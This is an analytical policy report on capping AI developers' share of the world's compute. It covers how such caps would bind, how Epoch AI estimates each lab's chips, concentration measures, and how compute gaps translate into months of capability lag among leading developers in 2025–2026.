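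So officials will want to raise a threshold they use to decide whom to inspect, but will have to lower one they use to prevent a dangerous model. The EU's AI Office can move its threshold either way. Miotti and Wasil's treaty provides for a review at least once a year, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's threshold to come down over time. Each reduction would be harder to enforce than the last, since chips are also getting cheaper and faster. As Aguirre concedes, the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips.

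Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They forecast that the number of models covered would stay nearly constant, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 and an uncertainty range of 6 to 35.

The drawback of this stability is that a model can drop below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous. Kumar and Manning estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year. If the largest runs keep growing at that rate, a model that sets the record today will drop below the threshold in about a year and a half. This is a serious fault in a safety rule but a much smaller one in a rule about who is ahead, because a developer that has lost the lead can't dominate anybody. A share cap also measures a developer's position relative to others.

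### When a share cap would take effect

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the world's by a factor of G. The developer's share after t years is its compute divided by the world's, and both have been growing since the start, when the share was s₀:

s(t) = s₀ × (g ÷ G)^t

The share rises only if g is larger than G. A developer that quadruples its compute every year while the world triples its own gains a third on its previous share each year. A cap of c begins to bind, meaning that it starts to hold the developer back, when s(t) reaches c. Solving for t gives

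t = ln(c ÷ s₀) ÷ ln(g ÷ G)

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 11 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation at the end of 2025. Another four million or so had been sold but probably not yet installed. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates continued, OpenAI would reach a 25 percent cap in ln(25 ÷ 11) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3), or about 2.9 years, which would be late 2028.

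The date when a developer would reach 25 percent of the world's compute depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent, and a small change in the growth rate changes the date a lot. The table shows how many years it would take if the world's compute tripled every year.

| Developer's yearly growth | Starting from 10% | Starting from 11% | Starting from 15% |
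|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.9 years | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 4-fold | 3.2 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 5-fold | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |

The fourfold growth rate rests on only two years of data. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power capacity tripled each year, and because chips also became more efficient, computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects roughly the same growth in 2026. OpenAI's plans for 2027 would probably mean somewhat slower growth in power, perhaps 2.5-fold a year.

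Epoch AI has also calculated how the combined share of two developers could grow, with Anthropic and OpenAI in mind. If the pair start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. This assumption isn't far-fetched, given how fast Anthropic has grown. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which gave it the means to buy compute on a scale that few others can match.

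Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and the formula does break down at high shares. After six years it would give the two developers 112 percent of the world's compute. The formula assumes that the world total triples each year while the pair's compute quadruples. Because the pair's chips are part of that total, everyone else's growth would have to slow, from 2.75-fold in the first year to 1.5-fold once the pair have 60 percent. If everyone else's compute instead kept growing 2.75-fold a year, the pair would still have about 62 percent after five years. For a single developer, the same correction adds only about two months to the time it takes to go from 11 to 25 percent.

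Limits on funding may slow the leading developers before any law does. The industry's spending on chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising so quickly. Once the leading developers have taken up most of the compute that others now use, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. But by then they would already have the large share that a cap is meant to prevent.

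If the two developers each started with 10 percent of the world's compute, a 25 percent cap would stop their shares from growing after about 3.2 years. Together they could then hold half of the world's compute, compared with 80 percent in Epoch AI's illustration. Whether half is low enough depends on how likely the two are to act together. A 15 percent cap would take effect after about 1.4 years and limit their combined share to 30 percent.

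### What a share cap would permit

Under a share cap, a developer that has reached the limit can keep growing as fast as the world's total compute. If the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents tripled every year for five years, a 25 percent share would rise from 4 million to 972 million. A share cap would not protect people who fear that AI becomes uncontrollable above some level of compute, since all the developers at the cap would cross that level at about the same time. They need a fixed limit on training runs or on total production.

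If the goal is to prevent a decisive lead, the growth that a share cap permits is less of a problem, and the condition it places on that growth is an advantage. A developer at a 25 percent cap may add one chip only when the rest of the world has added three. It would therefore want other companies to build quickly, whereas today it competes with them for the same chips. The developer could become a generous supplier and investor. It could also be tempted to set up companies that are independent only on paper, or to argue that the official total should include old chips that nobody uses.

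Under a share cap of 25 percent, it takes at least four actors to use all the compute, and under a cap of 10 percent, at least ten. Kumar and Manning apply the same arithmetic to training runs. If the largest run in a year takes half of all the compute spent on training released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, while if it takes 5 percent, up to twenty can. In their data, GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent of that compute in 2020, and Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, for 15 percent. A share cap wouldn't create the developers needed to use the rest of the compute, and it could leave good chips idle if too few companies had the money and skill to use them.

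### When rivals build less than expected

Whether a company complies with a share cap depends partly on how much compute others build. Suppose a developer plans to have 12 million H100-equivalents in a year, and expects the world's working stock to triple by then from 16 million to 48 million. That would put it exactly at a 25 percent cap. If the world's stock only doubles, to 32 million, the same 12 million will be 37.5 percent of it, and the developer will be breaking the law. Companies commit to data centres well before they open, so forecasting errors like this would be common.

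A fixed cap of, say, 12 million would avoid this uncertainty. The developer would know when it signed the contract whether the data centre was legal, and its rivals' actions could not change that.

A share cap is harshest when rivals leave the industry. In the earlier four-firm example, Aster and Birch each had 30 percent after the cap took effect, Cedar had 25 and Dune 15. Suppose Dune goes bankrupt and scraps its chips. Aster's share rises to 35 percent, even though it has bought no chips. Selling some to Cedar can't bring all three remaining firms under the cap, because their shares must add up to 100 percent and at least one will always have a third or more. Scrapping chips won't help either, because that shrinks the total too. The three can comply only if a fourth firm appears, or if the regulator counts idle chips in the total and makes the firms leave a tenth of all chips unused.

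A firm with 20 percent of the world's compute would reach a 25 percent cap without buying any chips if other firms retired a fifth of the world's total. This is unlikely while the industry is tripling every year, but it could happen in a crash, and the strongest company would then have to get rid of chips when nobody else wanted them.

A regulator could soften the rule for firms that go over the cap through no action of their own by letting them keep the compute they have but add none until their share falls below 25 percent again. This is fairer and would be much easier to plan around. But if Aster's rivals failed one after another, Aster could end up with all the remaining compute without ever breaking the rule. The regulator would therefore also need a say in what happens to a failing company's chips, so that they went to a buyer with room under the cap instead of being scrapped.

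### Fixed number or share

A fixed cap on each actor's total has none of these problems with rivals, but it gets stricter every year that the industry grows. With a cap of two million H100-equivalents, ten actors could have held everything that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If that stock kept tripling every year, holding it would take 90 actors by the end of 2027. Far fewer than 90 companies could run two million H100-equivalents each, so the cap would limit the whole industry's total compute. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but a government that only wanted to prevent domination would have to keep raising the cap. Raising it in step with the world's stock would amount to a share cap, except that every revision would bring more lobbying.

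A cap on each actor's share of compute is better for preventing one actor's dominance, because dominance depends on how far that actor is ahead of the others. A fixed number is better suited to preventing dangerous models, since a model may be dangerous regardless of who else has one. A government could adopt both rules without conflict. For example, it could ban training runs above a fixed size for everyone and also keep each developer below a quarter of the world's compute.

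If officials didn't update a fixed limit on training runs, it would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved. A share cap could stay at the same percentage, but officials would need to measure the world's compute and every large actor's share of it each year. Without those measurements, nobody could tell whether a company had 20 percent or 30.

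## How can an actor's share of frontier compute be measured?

AI developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so an official applying a share cap today would have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI produces the most complete public estimates. It first estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, then who owns them, and then who uses them. By these estimates, OpenAI had 9, 11 or 28 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on what counts as the total.

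### From sales to chips

Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute. The company reports its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter, but not how many of each model it sold. Epoch AI divides the revenue among the models, mostly by following what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and takes an average price for each model from press reports and analysts:

chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

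For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, this gives 4.3 million chips sold by October 2025, based on about $126 billion in revenue at a little under $30,000 a chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company had sold 4 million by then, excluding China. For the newer Blackwell generation, Huang's figure was 3 million and Epoch AI's was 2.54 million, about 15 percent lower.

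Epoch AI's total was close to Huang's numbers for an outside estimate, but the gap would matter under a cap. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. If Huang's numbers are right, Epoch AI's total was too low by nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what OpenAI uses.

Other manufacturers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements to investors, and the price of the chips from the cost of their parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one company disclosure about Trainium2, and for Huawei, on analysts' estimates. In most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

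### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents compare chips by their top rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which represents each number with eight binary digits. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Developers now use 8-bit numbers widely, and another format would usually give similar ratios between chips, because halving the digits tends to double a chip's speed.

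Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out differences in memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the later H200 has 141, but each counts as one H100-equivalent. A language model repeatedly reads its weights from memory as it generates text, so a chip with more and faster memory can serve more users than another chip with the same rated speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A developer with mostly new chips may therefore have a larger share of the capacity to run agents than its H100-equivalents suggest.

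The unit also does not account for networking. A hundred thousand chips count the same whether they are in one tightly linked cluster, where they can train a large model together, or scattered over a hundred sites, where that would be much harder. The unit does not measure utilisation either, meaning how much of its rated speed a chip delivers in practice. If two developers have the same chips, but one gets half the rated speed out of them and the other a quarter, the first does twice the work with an equal share.

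A regulator might still prefer rated speed because anyone can look it up, but manufacturers can design chips around it. Nvidia made the H20 for China to stay within US export controls, and by rated speed it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would encourage manufacturers to make chips that perform better than their rated speed suggests.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that had still been true in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was building AI data centres as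 fast as it could. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for Meta to about 13 percent. It assigns 21 percent to Microsoft and about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google.

Google is the largest owner of compute when the count includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. At the end of 2025, it had about 5 million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them TPUs, out of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold. By Epoch AI's count, the five hyperscalers' combined share had risen to 71 percent, from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

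Google, with a quarter of the world's chips, would be right at a 25 percent cap on ownership. The 90 percent interval for its fleet is 4.25 to 5.85 million chips, or 21 to 29 percent of the world total of 20 million. The uncertainty about its share is probably somewhat smaller, because some errors in the two estimates partly cancel. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, both Google's fleet and the world total are larger.

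Epoch AI also defines "owner" loosely. It uses no strict legal test and warns that outside investors own part of some data centres, such as Meta's planned Hyperion site, often through a joint venture. A statute would need a definition that companies' lawyers could not easily get around.

### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so Epoch AI has to estimate their compute from other evidence. For OpenAI the best evidence is the 1,900 megawatts of power capacity that it disclosed for the end of 2025. The conversion is

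H100-equivalents = power ÷ power per chip × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100)

An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s comes to about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI would therefore have had 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) arrives at 1.74 million by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers added chips in the same mix that Nvidia sold each year, with some delay for installation.

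OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimates based on power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 384,000 H100-equivalents from power and 506,000 from spending.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI had an incentive to understate a competitor's capacity. Multiplying that power by the efficiency of a fleet that uses about half its power for Trainium2 chips gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's data centres in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 of these, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, while according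 to the memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap.

To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owns and subtracts those that were probably still waiting to be installed, which leaves about 3.4 million. Google has said that about half its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research use 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. Epoch AI uses the same method for Meta and assigns about half of the company's running chips to its frontier AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that these guesses are rough.

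The compute of SpaceX's lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is the easiest to estimate, because most of its chips were in the two Colossus data centres. Researchers can track such sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together these equal about 554,000 H100s. The main uncertainty is whether any of the next 110,000 chips were running by 31 December.

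The table gives Epoch AI's launch estimates for the end of 2025, with each developer's share of three different totals.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9% | 11% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 8% | 10% | 26% |
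| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6% | 7% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5% | 6% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3% | 4% | 10% |

A later run of the SpaceXAI model gives 635,000, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000. This changes every other actor's share by less than one percentage point.

### Dividing by what?

A 25 percent cap on compute use would not have affected OpenAI if its share were measured against all chips sold or all chips running. OpenAI would have exceeded the cap only if its share were measured against the combined compute of the five leading developers, and by that measure DeepMind would have exceeded it too.

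The number of chips running is uncertain. Epoch AI gets its figure of 16 million by assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If they take six, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share rises to 15 percent. Even the top of OpenAI's interval divided by 12 million gives only 18 percent, so OpenAI almost certainly had less than a quarter of the world's compute.

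A developer's share of the five developers' total compute is uncertain. If the other four are held at their median estimates, the interval for OpenAI's share runs from 22 to 33 percent, and DeepMind's runs from 18 to 36 percent. A regulator could not have used these figures to prove in court that either developer's share was above 25 percent.

The total for leading developers also depends on which companies are counted. Epoch AI's list has only American companies, and it leaves out the internal labs of Microsoft and Amazon, about which little is known. Adding excluded developers with a combined 845,000 H100-equivalents would have lowered OpenAI's share to 25 percent, and about 205,000 would have been enough to do the same for DeepMind. Under a cap, the largest developers would have a strong reason to argue that many other companies are at the frontier.

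Measuring an actor's share against all chips running worldwide avoids the need for a list of frontier developers, but that total includes many chips that do nothing for frontier AI, such as those that rank advertisements or simulate physics. It is probably still the best choice, with a lower percentage than a cap based on frontier developers' compute would use. At the end of 2025, a quarter of the five developers' combined compute was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a little under 10 percent of the compute running worldwide. A 10 percent cap on the world total would therefore have been about as strict as a 25 percent cap on the five developers' total.

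A measure of compute share would still need rules for old chips. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, which makes little difference while sales grow so fast that most chips are new. If growth slowed, retired chips would make up more of the total, and everyone's share would look smaller than it was.

### The Herfindahl index

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 20 percent adds 400 points, while two firms with 10 percent each add a total of 200.

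For the five developers, using unrounded shares, the sum is

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 = 2,219

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 4.5. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so the five were close to evenly matched. US merger guidelines issued in 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, but any market with only five firms exceeds that.

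The index has the same problem as the cap, in that the result depends on which total is used as the denominator. If shares are measured against all running chips, the five developers add only about 325 points to the index, and the total would be little higher if every other actor's share were small.

The index shows the effect of a merger well. If OpenAI and Anthropic combined, it would rise by about 1,100 points, to roughly 3,320. But it is poor at detecting a decisive lead. A market with one developer at 40 percent and twelve at 5 percent scores 1,900, while a market with five equal developers scores 2,000, even though the leader in the first market has eight times as much compute as anyone else. A government worried about domination should look at the largest share and the gap between it and the second largest. In December 2025 that gap was small. OpenAI had about 10 percent more compute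 than DeepMind, and the intervals around the two estimates overlap so much that DeepMind may have been ahead.

### Changes in 2026

Epoch AI's documentation has no complete set of estimates for 2026, but some figures have clearly changed. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million, nearly twice what it had in December. Anthropic gained about 280,000 from Colossus 1 and about 200,000 at Amazon's site in Indiana. Those two additions alone would take it from 1.19 million to about 1.67 million.

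Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole year. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic had probably closed much of the gap with OpenAI, but spending is a poor substitute for a count of chips. Anthropic pays SpaceX at a rate of $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, almost as much as OpenAI spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

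Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the forecast in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to only two companies"). Patel expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with half of the new capacity going to the two companies by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so the two companies' half would provide more compute than everything installed before it.

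The forecast also requires the two companies to take more than half of the compute added in 2028, or to get better chips than everyone else. If they start with less than half of all compute and get half of each addition, they will stay below half. Passing half is possible, and in Epoch AI's illustration of their growth, the two companies reach about half by early 2029.

However, the two sources are not fully independent. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of chip prices and of how Google and Meta divide their compute. SemiAnalysis also sells research on the AI industry, so it benefits from interest in the data-centre boom.

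### Whose compute is it?

If a rule counted chips for both their owner and their tenant, the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1 would count toward the totals of both SpaceX, which owns them, and Anthropic, which rents them, and the shares would add up to more than 100 percent. A cap meant to prevent a decisive lead should count rented chips toward the tenant's share, because the tenant can train models on them. The regulator would need to know when the lease ends, because the owner may then take the chips back for its own lab.

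Some chips pass through several companies. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to others. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026. To enforce a cap on compute share, regulators would have to trace each chip to its final user.

Compute is harder to attribute when a cloud company runs another firm's model for its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. This may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, and counting it as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's share of the five developers' total from 28 to about 33 percent. But OpenAI may be unable to redirect those chips to research, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute that clouds use to serve Claude and books all the revenue. Epoch AI therefore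 counts that compute, about 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025, but leaves out Microsoft's. Counting by payment and revenue is reasonable for a researcher who has to work from company accounts, but it would be a mistake in a law, because a developer could reduce its share by rewriting a contract. A law should instead attribute chips to whichever company can decide to use them for something else.

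By that test, compute should be measured for the parent company rather than the lab, because Alphabet's management can move chips from its search engine to DeepMind whenever it likes. Google has about a quarter of the world's compute if everything it owns is counted, about a sixth if what it rents to outsiders is excluded, and about a tenth if only DeepMind's compute is counted. The middle figure suits a cap best because it includes the chips Google could quickly move to frontier research and excludes those it has promised to others.

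Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, raise the same issue at Meta. They may use around half of its running chips, though Epoch AI's interval for the frontier lab's share is wide, at 33 to 81 percent. The largest recommenders are now transformers, like chatbots, and run on the same kinds of chip. Exempting them would let Meta hold a large reserve outside the cap, and an inspector would have trouble telling whether a given cluster was ranking advertisements. Including them would restrict an ordinary business that threatens nobody's sovereignty. It would be safer to include them and account for their compute when setting the cap's percentage.

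Contracts for future capacity are easier to deal with, because a rule could count chips when they start running and require companies to report contracts when they sign them, so that the regulator can anticipate a breach. Counting all of Meta's $14.2 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave when it was signed in 2025 would have exaggerated Meta's compute. The contract works out to about $2.3 billion a year, but in early 2026 Meta was paying at most a third of that rate because much of the capacity wasn't ready.

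### What developers could publish

In December 2026, the research site Our World in Data published an article calling on AI companies to disclose the compute used to train each of their models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), a summary by co-author Ritchie, argues that companies already have these figures, because regulators require them, and could release them the same day. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and researchers cannot estimate the compute at all for half of the models, including almost every leading one from the past year. Ritchie wants the figures mainly to find out how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. If most of it comes from compute, the time needed to build data centres and power grids will limit how fast AI can advance.

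Publishing training compute would help with a fixed limit on training runs, but it would help much less with a share cap because it leaves out inference and experiments. Experiments took more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did. A developer could publish a modest figure for its newest model and still have more chips than anyone else.

The useful disclosures for a share cap are how many chips of each type a company has running, who supplies them, and how many its AI lab can use. Epoch AI's intervals show how much such facts help. SpaceX described its data centres in detail when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and the top of the interval for its lab is only 1.3 times the bottom. The ratio is about 1.7 for OpenAI, which disclosed its power capacity. It is 2.5 or more for DeepMind and Meta's lab, although their parent companies publish detailed quarterly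 accounts. Google and Meta could remove much of that uncertainty by each publishing the percentage of their running AI chips that goes to the frontier lab.

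## Does a larger share of compute bring greater AI capability?

More compute brings greater capability, but a large gap in compute gives the leader only a fairly short lead. At recent rates of progress, a developer with half the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about two to four months behind. Better data, research or management can outweigh that disadvantage. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet it had the top-ranked model in November 2026. A tenfold gap is much harder to overcome, and the developers who come close do so partly by learning from the leaders.

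### What a doubling of compute buys

Researchers measure a language model's error by how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. A scaling law describes how this error falls as training compute grows. In its simplest form, the law is

error = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

where C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan put α at about 0.05. With that value, doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the error falls by about 3.4 percent. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11 percent. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

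Those numbers are out of date, but the general pattern of small, predictable gains led companies to keep building larger models. A small drop in prediction error can make a model noticeably more useful, so the 3.4 percent drop doesn't mean a 3.4 percent gain in ability.

Since 2024, two changes have made the size of a training run a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models reason at length before answering, which takes more inference compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. On some mathematics and science tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

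Overall progress sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Yet OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

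Developers can also increase capability by using more inference compute. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but wrote an average of 62,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task, compared with Astra's 27,000 (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

### From a compute gap to a gap in months

Researchers express the benefit of better methods as effective compute:

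effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If methods become three times as efficient, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^25.

This makes it possible to convert a compute gap into time. Suppose a follower has a fraction f of the leader's compute, everyone's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of a each year. The follower's budget rises while the cost of matching the leader's present model falls. They meet after

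t = ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(g × a)

years. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a follower with half the leader's compute needs ln 2 ÷ ln 12 = 0.28 years, a little over three months. With a tenth of the compute, it needs about eleven months. By then the leader has moved on, so the follower stays that far behind for as long as the growth rates last.

Nobody knows the efficiency rate well. The threefold figure matches *The Price of Progress* (2025), which derived it from the falling cost of running open models on standard tests, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the rate at about 6.3-fold. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold by tracking the model that reached each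 level of capability with the least compute. The table shows what these rates imply if compute grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with half the leader's compute | Lag with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.0 months | 13.3 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 6.3-fold | 2.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 10-fold | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| 60-fold | 1.5 months | 5.0 months |

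The estimates differ by a factor of 30, but the lags differ much less because the formula uses the logarithm of the growth rate. If efficiency grows between threefold and tenfold and both developers use their chips in the same way, a developer at a 25 percent cap would be about three to four and a half months ahead of a rival with 10 percent of the world's compute.

Slower progress would lengthen these leads. If the industry stopped adding compute and efficiency still tripled each year, a developer with half the leader's compute would be nearly eight months behind, and one with a tenth of the leader's compute would be more than two years behind. Faster progress shortens the lag in months but doesn't narrow the gap in capability, because models improve more each month.

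The formula assumes that everyone has the same methods. That is often false, and the developers' actual records show how much it matters.

### Compute rank and capability rank

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the highest-ranked model from any other company. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the same two models led Epoch AI's index. The table compares this ranking with Epoch AI's estimates of compute use eleven months earlier. The third column gives the lag behind OpenAI that the formula predicts, assuming fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency.

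| Developer | Compute in December 2025, relative to OpenAI | Predicted lag | Capability rank in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | None | Second |
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 0.5 months | Third |
| Anthropic | 68% | 1.8 months | First |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 57% | 2.7 months | Below the top three |
| SpaceXAI | 35% | 5.0 months | Below the top three |

The three developers with the most compute also had the three best models, but in a different order. This is roughly what the formula would lead us to expect, since it predicts a gap of under two months between OpenAI and Anthropic. One good release is enough to reverse such a small advantage, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the recent period.

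The lead has changed hands several times. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-4 topped that index for about a year after March 2023, but when Epoch AI compared the leads, no later model had stayed first for much more than three months.

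This comparison is a weak test of whether compute matters. The developers trained their November models partly on chips acquired during 2026, when Anthropic's supply was growing especially fast. They also use much of their compute to serve customers, in proportions that outsiders can only estimate. With only five developers, one company's bad year can change the result, as Google's nearly did.

### Google's slump and recovery

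Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview topped the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in February 2026, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. But Google had also agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its newest TPUs and had signed a deal with Meta. Google's own researchers were soon competing for the remaining chips, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, which cites a Bloomberg report.

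Google then missed its June date for a new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to press reports cited in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), Google discarded several candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its line of smaller models. Flash models take less compute to modify than the larger model, so several teams could try out ideas on them at once. By early September, Google's best model ranked tenth.

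In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis blamed Google's chip deals for its falling behind the best AI models. They wrote that Google was selling more than a fifth of its TPU shipments from mid-2026 to the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, on long contracts that left no hope of getting the chips back for DeepMind. They also blamed the departure of senior researchers and a slow, timid culture, and put Google's chance of ever catching up again at zero.

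Less than two months later, Gemini 4 Argon tied GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points above Google's previous large model. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced its general release on 13 October. Some Google employees, however, thought Argon performed worse in practice than on benchmarks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Argon上线，谷歌重回第一梯队，但员工争议与成本窗口并存* (2026) ("Gemini 4 Argon goes live"), though executives disputed this. When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder set of tests later that month, Argon fell seven points behind Astra. But Google kept releasing models, and by mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon was about two points behind OpenAI's newest. Even SemiAnalysis became somewhat less critical. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, called the next version, Gemini 4 Neon, "an impressive improvement"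 but still overrated.

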